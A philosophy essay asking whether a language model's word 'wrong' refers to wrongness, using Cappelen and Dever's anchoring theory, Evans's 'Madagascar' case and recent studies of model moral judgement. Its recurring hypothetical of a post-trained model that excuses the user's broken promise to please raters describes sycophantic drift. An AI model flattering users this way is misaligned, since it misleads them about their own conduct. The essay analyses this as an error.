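If error theorists are right that human moral words refer to nothing, then a model that inherits the reference of "wrong" from humans has a word that refers to nothing too. The model's word could still refer if training linked it directly to a property, much as a developer can link a program's output to ducks by training it on thousands of photographs labelled "duck" or "not duck". Cappelen and Dever develop a detailed theory of this kind, but they designed it for classifying programs, so applying it to "wrong" extends their theory.

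### From baptism to training

Kripke's theory depends on baptisms and intentions, but a computer program can't point at a thing to name it, and it may not intend anything. Taken literally, the theory seems to imply that a program's outputs are about nothing. Cappelen and Dever blame the theory for this. They call externalist theories "anthropocentric" because externalists studied only human speakers and included details peculiar to human beings.

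Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, propose abstracting from those details, and they illustrate this with an economic analogy. Recessions in our economies involve things like high unemployment and stagnant wages. Creatures who lived by barter, with no banks or jobs, couldn't have a recession in that form. But a recession is basically a slowdown in economic growth, so certain changes in their bartering could amount to one, whereas all of them needing haircuts could not.

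In their book, Cappelen and Dever imagine a credit program, SmartCredit, that takes in data about a loan applicant and puts out a verdict such as "Lucie is high risk". A developer trained its network on the labelled records of many people until the output correlated with some property of those people. On Cappelen and Dever's theory, this history makes the output about that property. The words on the screen don't determine what the output is about, since a programmer could make the same network print "tangerine" instead. Cappelen and Dever call the general relation anchoring. A baptism is one way to anchor a word, and training is another.

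The labels used in training supply a standard that an output can meet or miss, which helps answer the worry that anyone could now claim that anything refers. A program that marks a reliable borrower as high risk, for example, has made an error. In the 2024 paper, a character named Alex says that his pet rock is telling him it's snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs, takes part in no conventions and belongs to no chain of uses. Alex replies that these are human standards, and that rocks get their contents from the position of their quartz crystals. Cappelen and Dever think Alex must explain how crystals could give the rock truth conditions, that is, make it right in some circumstances and mistaken in others. Nothing the rock does would count as an error comparable to the program's.

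### Choosing a theory by what it lets us know

Several theories could remain after the abstraction, so Cappelen and Dever need a way to choose among them. They start from Timothy Williamson's principle that, roughly, a good interpretation of a speaker maximises the knowledge it attributes to that speaker. Because a credit program may not know anything, they instead prefer the theory on which the people who interpret its outputs gain the most knowledge.

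The way people use names illustrates why knowledge might matter to reference. In the 2024 paper, Cappelen and Dever suggest that a name refers through a causal chain rather than through the speaker's beliefs, because we use names to gather and pass on information about distant things that we know imperfectly. If "Peano" referred to whoever fitted each speaker's beliefs, Luke and his logic teacher would be talking about different men, and the teacher couldn't correct him.

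On one theory, SmartCredit's "high risk" refers to being unlikely to repay. On another, it refers to having data that make a certain sum inside the network large. The first theory is better because it makes the verdict worth reading. If it is true and the program is reliable, a bank clerk who reads the verdict learns something about Lucie, whereas on the second theory she learns something about arithmetic.

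The proviso matters because the clerk would learn nothing about Lucie's chances of repaying, on either theory, if the program were no more accurate than a coin toss. Knowledge maximisation therefore favours a referent only when the program tracks it fairly well, so we still need an account of what the program tracks.

### What the labels leave open

Suppose that a bank's staff label ten thousand past borrowers, and that one of them marks everybody from a certain street as high risk because a thief once robbed him there. Cappelen and Dever's discussion leaves at least three candidates for what the program's "high risk" then refers to:

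- The property that the labelled cases share. Here that is something like being unlikely to repay *or* living on that street.
- The property that the labeller intends. The staff meant to pick out people unlikely to repay, and the labels for the street are mistakes.
- The simplest property that scores well, meaning the simplest one that agrees with the labels closely enough. This is probably being unlikely to repay, because mentioning the street complicates the description and improves the match only slightly. If half the borrowers came from that street, the answer might change.

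The labelled cases also share more than one property. Near the end of the book, Cappelen and Dever use a stop-sign detector to show that training cases don't settle which property a program detects. If every stop sign in the training photographs is a red octagon on a pole, for example, the photographs fit "stop sign" and "red octagon on a pole" equally well. Adding a photograph of a red octagon on a shop front, labelled as a stop sign, would rule out "red octagon on a pole", but no finite set of examples would rule out every alternative.

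If the labellers' intention fixes what a model's "wrong" refers to, the word refers to whatever the human word refers to, since the labellers presumably mean by "wrong" what everyone else means. Training is then another way for the model to inherit the human word's reference. Appealing to their intention also doesn't help against error theory, because labellers who intend to mark a property that doesn't exist haven't attached the word to anything. Only the other two candidates could give a model's "wrong" a referent that the human word lacks.

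### Thirty mislabelled acts

Suppose people read descriptions of 1,000 acts and label each one "wrong" or "not wrong". Assume for the sake of argument that some acts really are wrong, and that 30 of the labels are mistaken. After training on these labels, a model's word "wrong" could refer to actual wrongness or to the property of being called wrong by the labellers. The two properties coincide in 970 cases.

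Suppose one model's predictions follow actual wrongness and another's follow the labellers' verdicts. Each model gives a probability of 0.99 when the property it follows is present and 0.01 when it is absent. The Brier score, one of several ways to score such predictions, is the average squared gap between prediction and label, with labels counted as 1 or 0. The second model always misses by 0.01, so its score is 0.0001. The first does equally well on 970 acts but misses by 0.99 on the 30 whose labels are wrong, so its score is (970 × 0.0001 + 30 × 0.9801) ÷ 1,000 = 0.0295.

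Logarithmic loss, or log loss, is closer to what developers use to train language models. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.010 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.605 when it is 0.01. Lower is better for every score in the table.

| Predictions follow | Brier score, one term | Brier score, two terms | Log loss |
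|---|---|---|---|
| Actual wrongness | 0.0295 | 0.0590 | 0.148 |
| The labellers' verdicts | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.010 |

The verdicts score better on every measure because the labels are the verdicts. But if the word refers to the simplest property that scores well, it could still refer to wrongness, provided that wrongness is the simpler of the two and scores well enough. If an average of up to 0.05 is good enough, wrongness qualifies under the one-term Brier score but not under log loss. The referent of the model's word would then depend on the scoring rule, even with the same 1,000 acts and the same labels.

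The two-term column uses a variant of the Brier score that adds the error on "not wrong" to the error on "wrong". With only two labels, this doubles every score, and the resulting 0.0590 is above the 0.05 tolerance. Cappelen and Dever state the one-term formula but calculate their figures with the two-term one. Doubling every score can't plausibly change what a word refers to, so a fixed number like 0.05 can't be the right kind of threshold.

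A better threshold would be relative to the score of a model that always answers 0.5, which gets 0.25 on the one-term Brier score and about 0.693 on log loss. A Brier tolerance of 0.05 is a fifth of that model's score, and the equivalent tolerance for log loss is about 0.139, so wrongness still narrowly fails under log loss. The result also depends on confidence. If the predictions were 0.999 and 0.001, the first model's Brier score would hardly change, but its log loss would rise to about 0.208, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A model's "wrong" could then lose its connection to wrongness just because the model became more confident.

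A defender of the third candidate needs to explain why a particular score and tolerance are the right ones. The knowledge principle might provide a reason, but developers usually choose a loss function more for how well training runs than for what anyone hopes to learn from the output.

It also matters why the 30 labels are mistaken. If the labellers made random slips, a model could reproduce the mistakes only by memorising those acts, and on new acts it would still track wrongness as well as it could. But suppose that all 30 acts are lies told to spare somebody's feelings, which the labellers excuse but which are in fact wrong. A model can easily learn to excuse lies of that kind, including new ones. So the labellers' verdicts become a serious rival to wrongness as the referent of the model's word "wrong" only when their errors are systematic, as moral errors often are.

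In the credit case, the bank can wait a few years to see who repaid, then count the mislabelled borrowers and retrain the program. Nobody can check in this way whether the white lies were wrong. The figure of 30 was an assumption, and the people who made the labels would presumably have put it at zero.

### What raters label

Chatbots learn mainly from pretraining, where the label for each position in a text is whatever came next, rather than from lists of acts marked "wrong" and "not wrong". If anchoring by training applies here at all, the cases labelled "wrong" are the places in documents where a writer wrote "wrong" next. These places are alike in what the writers wrote, and only indirectly in anything about acts such as breaking a promise.

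Cappelen and Dever raise an even stranger possibility about GPT-3, an early OpenAI model trained partly on the Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Perhaps the way the archive extracts and stores text helps to determine what the model's sentences mean. They suggest this only to show that the ordinary conventions of English aren't the only thing that could settle those meanings. The idea is unattractive for "wrong". If the archive's software happened to skip pages with many footnotes, the model would be trained on less moral philosophy and might make worse moral judgements, but that is no reason to think its "wrong" would refer to something else.

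Post-training looks more promising because somebody judges the model's own replies. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by Coelho Mollo and Millière, argues that this can give a model's outputs a connection to the world that pretraining may not. As Grindrod explains their argument, it sets two conditions for an internal state to be about something:

1. The state has to carry causal information about the thing. Text can provide this, just as Grindrod's only link to Aristotle runs through historical writing and testimony.
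2. The system's history has to have given it a function that involves the world. Evolution gave the frog's eyes, brain and tongue the function of catching flies. When the frog shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt, it has misrepresented the dirt as a fly.

Predicting the next word seems to concern only relations between words. Training with human feedback adds a standard from outside language, because it rewards replies for getting facts about the world right. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore think that models trained this way are clearer candidates for reference than models without such training.

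This is plausible for "Birmingham", because a rater can look up the city's population. It works less well for "wrong". A frog gets fed when it catches a fly and not when it catches dirt, which is why its function concerns flies. A model gets rewarded for moral claims that raters like, whether or not they are true, so its function would be to produce moral claims that raters approve of. Raters sometimes approve of false population figures too, but there the truth usually explains their approval. Whether truth also explains their approval of moral claims depends on the questions about human speakers that Boyd and his critics dispute. If wrongness regulates how people use "wrong", it presumably regulates how raters use it too, and their feedback could pass that on to the model.

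Raters also judge whole replies rather than the word "wrong". Suppose a user asks whether she was wrong to miss her mother's birthday. A rater might prefer the reply that says she wasn't, either because he agrees with it or because the other reply was rude or too long. The developer typically uses many such preferences to train a second network, called a reward model, which can score any reply. If training anchors anything to the property of being preferred by raters, it most clearly anchors that score. The word "wrong" appears both in replies that raters liked and in replies that they didn't, sometimes to say that an act was wrong and sometimes to say that it wasn't.

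If the word "wrong" still goes with some property after this training, that property would be something like being an act that raters like to see called wrong. This differs from wrongness wherever raters prefer reassurance to accuracy. It also differs from what the raters believe to be wrong, since a rater can think that the user should have gone to the birthday party and still prefer the kinder reply. The labeller's intention doesn't settle what the word refers to either, because a rater who clicks on the better of two replies may not have meant anything by "wrong".

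Grindrod objects to making reference depend so heavily on feedback. He argues that post-training is a relatively marginal procedure, and that the impressive abilities that make people ask whether models mean anything come from pretraining. GPT-3, for example, did better on a range of language tasks than earlier models that had received extra training for them. Grindrod finds it odd that such a late, minor adjustment should determine whether a model means anything. He is criticizing Coelho Mollo and Millière's proposal, not Cappelen and Dever's book, but the objection would apply to any view on which "wrong" refers only because of ratings.

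The objection has some force, but the size of a step doesn't show how much it matters to reference. A ship takes years to build and a minute to name, but it has no name until someone gives it one. A stronger reason for doubt is that a pretrained model's word may already have a referent when the raters begin. Its reference could still change, but that would take more than a little training towards kinder replies.

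Users can also supply labels, for example by typing five acts into a chat, marking each as wrong or not wrong, and asking about a sixth. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that examples in a prompt can set a temporary standard for a model's output, though they note that this kind of grounding is unlike the human case. A great many properties would fit the five labelled acts, so the model's answer to the sixth depends almost entirely on what it had already learned about "wrong". The examples are therefore better at picking out one existing sense of the word than at giving it a referent.

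### Written principles

Anthropic, one of the developers that train on written principles, published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The document describes the values and character that the company hopes the models will have. Anthropic uses it in training, for example to have models rank possible replies. In it, the company writes that by "good" and "ethical" it generally means whatever these words ordinarily mean, with whatever status the correct theory of ethics gives them. It allows that everyday moral talk might turn out to be indeterminate or confused.

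The constitution's deferential intention is about as explicit as one can be, although it belongs to the company and not to the model. If the intention behind the labels decides what the model's "wrong" refers to, then a model trained this way uses "wrong" for whatever people use it for. Every difficulty in saying what people's "wrong" refers to would then apply to the model's "wrong" too. To give the word a new referent, a developer would have to do something else, such as define a wrong act as one that breaks the company's terms of service.

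The other two candidates depend less on what the document says than on how somebody applies it. Suppose a model ranks pairs of replies about broken promises by asking which is more ethical, and regularly favours the more apologetic one. The higher-ranked replies will then share an apologetic tone, whatever the company intended. Written principles still have an advantage over bare preferences, because a reader can check the ranking against the document and see that it is mistaken by that standard. But raters usually have written instructions too, so the difference is partly one of degree.

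Principles can't give moral words their first referent, because whoever applies the principles must already understand the words in them. Leverrier could introduce "Neptune" by a description only because "planet" and "orbit" already meant something. Similarly, an instruction to prefer the more ethical reply can direct a model's use of "wrong" only if "ethical" means something to the person or model ranking the replies. Otherwise, the reference of "wrong" is fixed by whatever the rankings happen to reward.

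### Knowledge when the facts are in dispute

The knowledge principle was supposed to settle what a word refers to when training leaves several candidates. In the SmartCredit case, the clerk can find out whether reading "high risk" as "unlikely to repay" gives her knowledge. But people disagree about which acts are wrong, so they also disagree about which interpretation of a model's "wrong" would give them moral knowledge.

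This doesn't refute the principle. Cappelen and Dever point out that the facts that give words their meanings need not be ones we consult when interpreting people. We understand "Aristotle was fond of dogs" without investigating the chain that leads back to Aristotle. Similarly, there could be a fact about which theory yields the most knowledge even if nobody could establish it. If eating meat is wrong, and a model reliably says so for good reasons, a reader who believes it on that basis may learn something, however many other readers disagree.

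Taken literally, the principle seems to select the wrong referent. If the model that follows the labellers' verdicts on the 1,000 acts uses "wrong" to refer to wrongness, at most 970 of its outputs are true, so at most 970 can give a reader knowledge. If its "wrong" refers to what the labellers call wrong, all 1,000 can. Counting items of knowledge would therefore favour the labellers' verdicts whenever labellers make mistakes, for "high risk" as much as for "wrong". So Cappelen and Dever need to weigh knowledge by its importance, and most people would rather know whether they wronged their mother than whether some strangers would say so.

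Weighing by importance is reasonable for a bank, whose staff agree about what they want to know, but moral disputes are partly disputes about importance. A devout reader might care most about whether an act offends God, and a utilitarian about how much suffering it causes. If reference depends on each reader's interests, the same reply could refer to one property for the first and another for the second, and neither could tell the other that the chatbot had made a mistake. If it depends on the interests of readers in general, those interests have to be combined, and any rule for combining them will favour some moral views over others.

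Moral deference raises another difficulty. Many pessimists can allow that the man who gave up meat on a friend's word has knowledge. But on a stricter view, nobody can come to *know* that an act is wrong merely by being told. Readers could then never gain moral knowledge that way from a chatbot whose "wrong" meant wrongness, but they might still learn something about raters if the word reported raters' opinions. By the principle, "wrong" should therefore be interpreted as a report of those opinions.

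Error theory leads to a similar result. If no act is wrong, there is no knowledge of wrongness to maximise, and any interpretation that makes the outputs true of something will yield more knowledge. The model's "wrong" would then refer to a property such as raters' disapproval, although the word has no referent when the raters use it. An error theorist might accept this, but a user who read "Breaking that promise was wrong" would mistake a claim about raters' reactions for a moral verdict.

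How people treat words can be evidence of what the words refer to, even when people disagree about which acts are wrong. Cappelen and Dever observe in the 2024 paper that externalism is true of our languages partly because of how we behave. We treat a name as belonging to the person at the start of the chain, and we accept corrections from experts. If we had ignored history and refused correction, a different theory would have fitted our words. Cappelen and Dever leave open whether such habits make the theory true or are only evidence for it. People's reactions to chatbots might matter in a similar way. Suppose users learn that a model excuses white lies only because its raters did. Those who think white lies are wrong will say the model was mistaken. Hardly anyone will defend it on the grounds that it was only reporting its raters' views. Likewise, a developer who finds a bad label will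 correct it rather than conclude that the word now covers one more kind of act.

Such reactions suggest that people use a model's "wrong" as a word for wrongness. They support that interpretation more directly than any calculation about knowledge does, but they rest on the assumption that the outputs of AI systems seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human sentences. Nikhil Mahant, reviewing the 2021 book in *Philosophical Quarterly*, identifies this as its "essential premise". The book then sets out to explain how the outputs have the contents they seem to have. Someone who doubts that they have those contents will first want an argument that they do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, for instance, attribute the appearance to readers' unnoticed pretence, and on their view a user who calls the model mistaken is only continuing that pretence.

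In their book, Cappelen and Dever looked for a general account of both human speech and trained networks, but they have since become less confident that one theory will cover both. The 2024 paper allows that AI systems might differ from us too much for one account to explain both. It also suggests that even within one language, different mechanisms might fix the contents of names, connectives such as "and", and moral vocabulary. If so, a program's "high risk" could be about risk because of how a bank trained it, while "wrong" in the same program's output could have got its referent in another way, or never got one.

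## Whether changed use changes what the word refers to

Suppose that a model's word "wrong" gets its reference from human writing, and that post-training then changes how the model applies the word. A user writes that he promised to drive his sister to hospital and went fishing instead. Before post-training, the model would usually have called this wrong. But the developer's raters dislike replies that criticise the user, so the post-trained model tells him that he did nothing wrong, although it still calls the same thing wrong when other people do it. The model may now be making mistakes about promises, or its "wrong" may have come to refer to something slightly different, such as wrongdoing by anyone except the user, in which case its reply is true.

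### How "Madagascar" came to name an island

Names can change their reference without anyone intending it, as Gareth Evans showed with "Madagascar". The word once named part of the African mainland. According to a Victorian book on place names that Evans quoted, Marco Polo misunderstood a report from Malay or Arab sailors, and his mistake moved a corrupt form of the name to the island. Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, simplifies the history to show the problem it poses for Kripke. In this version, Polo intends to use the name for whatever the sailors used it for, and everyone who learns it from him intends the same, so each link in the chain meets Kripke's condition. *Proper name change* (1998) points out that history connects us to Polo and Polo to the mainland, so on Kripke's picture we should still be talking about the mainland when we say "Madagascar", but we are plainly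 talking about the island.

The real history is more complicated. The Portuguese captain Diogo Dias, who came across the island around 1500, at first called it Saint Lawrence, and John Burgess, in *Madagascar revisited* (2014), places the decisive change in the sixteenth century. But the simplified case is possible, and in it the name's reference changes even though Polo intends to preserve it. The same could happen to "ethical", even if Anthropic writes in its constitution that the word has its ordinary meaning, or a developer builds a model to continue the usage of its training text, as Koch describes.

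Evans changed the theory to allow for such cases, according to *Evans*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes. He traced the information that speakers associate with a name back to its source, rather than tracing the name back to the original naming. The name refers to the *dominant* source of that information, whether or not the information fits it. Today's information about "Madagascar" comes from the island, so the name refers to the island even if some of that information is false.

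In another of Evans's examples, a boy nicknamed Turnip leaves his village. Fifty years later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the old villagers, wrongly thinking that the boy has come back, call him Turnip. The younger villagers pick up the name from them, and then the old ones die. If the old villagers passed on nothing about the boy, nearly everything the younger ones associate with "Turnip" comes from the hermit, and it has become his name. If they passed on many stories about the boy, he may remain the dominant source. In that case the younger villagers, on learning the whole story, would say that the hermit isn't Turnip.

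### Telling an error from a change

Evans left "dominant source" vague, as the University of Washington notes point out, and the term is especially vague when applied to a model. There is far more human writing than ratings in its training data, but the ratings may have much more effect on how the model replies to users. Cappelen and Dever deny in their book that dominance is a matter of counting, and suggest that it depends partly on what interpreters care about. They imagine a system that reports on "the economic outlook" using data from the whole United States. Over time it relies more and more on the Californian data, perhaps because they predict best. Cappelen and Dever think that whether its reports are now about California depends on things like whether users want precise knowledge about one state or more general knowledge about the country.

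Devitt treats a change of reference as gradual. When Dias looks at the island and says "Madagascar", his use counts toward changing the name's reference from the mainland to the island, and the reference changes once enough speakers do the same. Michaelson objects that this requires deciding how much weight to give each old and new use, and that it implies the sailors went on saying false things about the mainland for months after they landed. Michaelson thinks later events settle whether a use was a mere mistake or the start of a new practice. Louis Armstrong's improvised singing on "Heebie Jeebies" was the first scat singing only because other singers took up the style. Similarly, a misapplied name starts a new practice if people go on to use it routinely to coordinate their thoughts and actions about the new object. For a while, the same utterance may belong to both the old practice and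 the new one.

These philosophers were writing about names, so applying their ideas to "wrong" extends them. A model's new verdict is an error if most of what its output associates with the word still comes from whatever human writers were talking about, and if the people who rely on the model would call the verdict a mistake on learning what caused it. The word's reference has changed if a new property has become the main source, and people use the model's "wrong" to track that property and see nothing to correct when they learn the facts.

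By this test, the model that excuses the fisherman is in error. It still connects "wrong" with blame, guilt and apology, it still condemns broken promises in general, and the user would feel misled if he found out about the raters. Suppose instead a law firm trains a model until it applies "wrong" to whatever is likely to lose in court. The lawyers know this and consult the model for that purpose. When it calls a decent act wrong, they don't complain that it has made a mistake. Its word has probably come to refer to a legal risk, much as "Turnip" came to refer to the hermit. If the firm then offers the model to the public, people who don't know how it was trained will read "wrong" in the usual sense, and the same outputs will belong to two practices at once.

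### The cancer detector and its moral counterparts

Cappelen and Dever imagine a program for detecting cancer early. Its developers train it on labelled cases in the usual way, and then let it go on looking for patterns in new cases and adjusting its own categories. Eventually it disagrees with many of the original labels. This could have happened in three ways:

- The program has become better than its makers at detecting cancer, and it is correcting mistakes in their labels.
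- "Cancer" was a confused category, which lumped together different conditions and separated similar ones. The program has settled on a sounder category.
- The program has drifted to a random collection of features of blood chemistry that interest nobody.

For each case, they ask whether the program's outputs are still about cancer, and they think no simple application of Kripke's theory gives the answer. They point out that a human researcher whose work developed in the same three ways, and who kept using the word "cancer", would raise similar questions. They find it plausible that many such questions have no answer yet, because the answers will depend on decisions speakers make as these systems become part of life. In a hundred years, speakers may have settled habits of interpretation.

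Each kind of drift has a moral counterpart. For the first, suppose that raters see nothing wrong with an insurer charging loyal customers more because they are unlikely to complain. The model at first agrees with the raters, but after further training it calls the practice wrong. If the practice is wrong, the model has corrected the raters, so its "wrong" must refer to the same property as theirs. If the two words referred to different properties, the model's new verdict would not contradict the raters' verdict and so could not correct it.

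The second counterpart requires "wrong" to be a confused category, which it may well be. People apply the word to cruelty, to broken promises, and to eating a family dog that a car has killed. A model might come to apply "wrong" only to acts that someone affected could reasonably object to. It would then stop condemning the people who ate the dog, and it might start condemning a government for leaving debts to people not yet born. Speakers have responded in different ways to such discoveries about ordinary things. When biologists stopped classing whales as fish, most people concluded that whales had never been fish. When chemists found that jade was two different minerals, people went on calling both jade. Cappelen and Dever therefore seem right that speakers partly settle the matter, unless, as some philosophers think, a word refers to the sounder category whatever its users decide.

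In the third counterpart, the model's use of "wrong" depends on something trivial, such as whether the description of an act mentions a sum of money. Most people would call this model broken. Nobody uses its verdicts to find out which descriptions mention money, so the word has not become part of a new practice. But real post-training is less likely to produce random drift than drift towards whatever the training rewards, such as pleasing the person who asked. Developers have an interest in pleasing that person, so this is a more serious candidate for a new referent than a few features of somebody's blood.

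### What evidence would separate the three

There is no biopsy for wrongness, but several kinds of evidence would help.

One way to judge whether a model's new verdict is a correction is to check which features of a case change the verdict. A tester could describe the same broken promise twice, once as the user's own act and once as a stranger's. If the verdict reverses, the model is responding to something that hardly anybody thinks relevant to whether the act was wrong. If the verdict instead changes because the model treats an insurer's loyal customers like other people whom a company exploits, the new verdict looks more like a correction.

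Another way to tell whether a model has learned something or only changed how it uses a word is to look at what else changes along with the verdict. A model that has learned something about the insurer should also start recommending refunds and an apology. If it tells the fisherman that he did nothing wrong but then suggests that he ask his sister to forgive him, it has kept the rest of what it learned about wrongdoing, and only its use of "wrong" has changed.

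The training history matters most to an externalist. Developers can have a fuller record of it than anyone has of the history of "Madagascar", because they can keep every example and rating. They could train a second copy of the model without a disputed batch of ratings and see whether the old verdict returned. They could then show users what had caused the change and ask whether they still accepted the new verdict. One could use roughly the same method to find out whether the villagers' "Turnip" referred to the boy or the hermit.

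This evidence should reveal most cases in which a word's reference has drifted to something trivial. It is much less useful for distinguishing a correction from a shift in reference to a sounder category. That depends on whether the old verdicts were mistakes about one property or accurate reports of a muddled one, which only a moral theory could settle. A prejudice shared by the raters, users and testers could also pass all these checks, since none of them would see anything to correct.

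### Our words and alien contents

We might also have no word for a category that is sounder than ours. In their 2024 paper, Cappelen and Dever imagine a community where average lifespans are falling and a data-mining system searches medical records, weather patterns, crime reports and traffic data for the cause. The system identifies a crucial factor and reports that it is present in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor could be a known disease, or it could be something that we have no word or phrase to describe. Cappelen and Dever call the second kind of content alien.

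A language model could also use familiar words to express alien contents. Its output has the grammar of English, but Cappelen and Dever don't think this guarantees that it has the meanings of English. "The AI could be using our words to express its contents," they write. They claim only that this is possible, and they describe much of the paper as exploratory.

A model's use of "wrong" might follow some pattern in acts, people and phrasings that no English expression captures. The pattern might match human verdicts on theft and murder, so nobody would notice the difference until an unusual case came up. This is less likely than drift towards what pleases raters, which we can describe in English. Anyone who thinks a model does follow such a pattern would also have to explain why the word refers to the pattern and not to wrongness, since a model that disagrees with us about unusual cases may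 just be judging them badly.

Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways of coping with alien contents. One, which they call bridging, is to find a content of ours that corresponds well enough. In their example, someone who uses "wrong" to describe acts can treat an expressivist's "Murder is wrong" as a report that the speaker disapproves of murder. This isn't quite what the expressivist means, but it makes considerable sense of the conversation. A reader could similarly treat a model's "wrong" as a rough sign of wrongness that is unreliable in certain known cases.

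The other way is integration, which means acquiring the alien content ourselves. Stipulating that "gloobish" means whatever feature the system picks out when its red light flashes teaches us nothing about that feature. It would be better if "gloobish" came to stand for the feature itself, through our deferring to the system as we defer to botanists about elms. Cappelen and Dever doubt that this is straightforward, because deferring to someone may involve respecting them and thinking that they know more than we do, and neither attitude may be appropriate toward an AI system. With moral words there is also a danger of accidental integration, since people who take enough advice from a model might pick up its use of "wrong" without noticing, as the younger villagers picked up "Turnip".

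### What they conclude about alignment

Cappelen and Dever end the paper by applying all this to the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system's goals to match ours closely enough. Their example is a version of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids an AI system to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. They argue that building exactly this law into a system requires shared content, because we can't tell the system what to do if it has no concept of injury or harm. They conclude that we have to settle whether a system's contents are alien before we can think about aligning it.

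A developer can reward a model for harmless behaviour and check how it behaves, whatever its words mean, just as people train dogs not to bite children without first settling whether dogs have the concept of injury. So it seems too strong to say that training a model to be harmless requires it to mean what we mean by "harm". The requirement is more plausible for rules that a developer states in words and expects the model to apply to new situations. A model that meant something very different by "harm" could follow such a rule as it understood it and still hurt someone.

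Their second, more hopeful conclusion is that alien contents wouldn't force us to give up on the First Law, because we could look for an alien concept suitably related to harm. To find one, we could check whether facts about human flourishing help determine the concept's content, and consider what the distinction between flourishing and failing to flourish does for us. They think this would combine questions about ethics, content and what determines content in a single research project.

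The check they describe would rule out a concept unrelated to people's lives, but it wouldn't be enough by itself, because a poisoner's concept of an effective dose also depends on facts about human health. We would still need to know whether the system aimed at what the concept picked out or avoided it.

### Three studies of how models judge

Several research groups have recently measured how models make moral judgements. None set out to test reference, so the claims about reference below are inferences from their results.

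Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The 302 basic dilemmas had 585 variations, each of which spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, described the suffering vividly, or made the people affected close to the agent, so that the hostages became "your family". Each model answered each version 60 times, with different wordings and orders of the options. In the basic versions, 19 of the 22 models leaned towards keeping the rule. The variations made nearly all the models more likely to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

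In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, people's judgments shifted most when the victims were close to the agent (12.2 points), then when the suffering was vivid (10.5), and least when the benefit was explicit (8.3). Most models' judgments, by contrast, shifted most when the benefit was explicit. How often a model agreed with people on the basic dilemmas didn't predict whether its judgments shifted where theirs did. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small model, agreed with people on only 35% of the basic dilemmas, but its shifts in response to vivid suffering correlated with theirs at 0.61.

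Someone can call a room cold at dawn and warm at noon without changing what they mean by "cold", so sensitivity to context isn't in itself a change of reference. For an externalist, the results are some evidence that models respond to the same considerations as people in their moral choices but weigh them differently. That could mean that the models refer to what we refer to and weigh the considerations badly, or that they have begun to track a neighbouring property. The models chose between actions, such as killing the leader and refusing to, so the study didn't test how they apply the word "wrong". All 22 had been through post-training, so the study can't show what post-training changed. Newer models from most developers kept to the rules more firmly than older ones, but the cause could lie in pre-training or post-training.

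To compare languages, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, adapted English dilemmas about medicine, business, government and other fields for Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish speakers, replacing American companies and customs with local ones. This produced 1,852 situations with 9,260 descriptions of characters. The model has to decide whether an act is acceptable from the character's point of view. In an English example, a fire chief mistakenly thought he was allowed to take some wood that his firefighters had cut. The character cares about both ethics in public service and forgiving honest mistakes. When asked whether punishing the chief is acceptable, the model should answer "ambiguous".

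Lee and colleagues tested three small models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-4B, and scored them out of 100 with a measure that counts each kind of answer equally. Before any special prompting or training, the models scored between 64 and 69 in English, Chinese and Spanish, and between 53 and 55 in Korean, Hindi and Malay. The researchers then had the models choose relevant moral considerations from a list of 37 before answering, and trained them to use what they chose. This raised the average score by 3.71 points. The models chose different considerations in different languages. For one situation, a model chose reasoning from first principles in English, but in Korean it chose contractarianism, which bases morality on agreement.

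Language matters to an externalist because the Korean and English words have different histories, and a multilingual model continues both histories. If different properties regulated the two words, the model would inherit two referents. But the lower scores in Malay or Hindi are more likely to come from less training text than from a different referent. Choosing different considerations in different languages doesn't show a different referent either, because two people can agree that a bribe was wrong and disagree about why. The scores are also limited as evidence because the scenarios differ between languages and the right answer depends on the character's values. A model could score full marks by reporting other people's views accurately without ever calling anything wrong itself.

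Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked in models' internal activity for the five moral concerns of a psychological theory, which are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they gave a model short scenarios, recorded its internal activity at the end of each one, and subtracted the average activity for scenarios of other kinds. This gave them a direction in the model's activity for each concern. They tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, and found that the models separated the concerns in ways that fitted the human labels. Adding a direction to a model's activity changed its moral answers in predictable ways.

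This study bears directly on the fisherman's case because its 14 models were seven pairs, each with one version from before post-training and one from after. Yu and colleagues found that the moral structure arises in pretraining and that post-training "selectively" rewires it. On Evans's account, this is modest evidence that human writing is still the dominant source of the information associated with moral words in post-trained models. However, the directions separate kinds of moral concern, such as loyalty and sanctity, and the rewiring might have left those differences intact while changing how a model distinguishes wrong acts from permissible ones. An externalist will add that internal structure can't settle reference, since Putnam's speakers had the same states of mind but referred to different liquids.

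Researchers could run a more direct test on the same seven pairs. They could describe a broken promise to both versions of each model, first as the user's act and then as a stranger's, and compare how often each version calls it wrong. If only the post-trained version called it wrong less often when the user did it, its use of "wrong" would have changed in the way the fisherman example supposes. Whether the reference had changed too would still depend on what people then used its verdicts for.

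## Reference magnetism and the model's own moral words

Several properties will probably fit a model's use of "wrong", however much researchers learn about that use and how post-training changed it. David Lewis thought that what a word refers to also depends on the candidate properties themselves, because some are better suited to being meant than others. If wrongness is one of the better-suited properties, a model's word "wrong" might refer to it even if the model applies the word rather badly.

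### Fit and eligibility

Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, contrast negative charge with the property of being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. Sharing negative charge makes two electrons alike, but sharing the second property doesn't make an electron and a teaspoon handle alike in any way that matters. Lewis called a property "natural" to the extent that sharing it makes things alike, and he suggested measuring this, roughly, by the length of the property's shortest definition in terms of perfectly natural properties. Many philosophers now say "elite" instead, which avoids confusion with "naturalism" about morality, the separate view that moral properties are identical to ones that science or ordinary observation can study.

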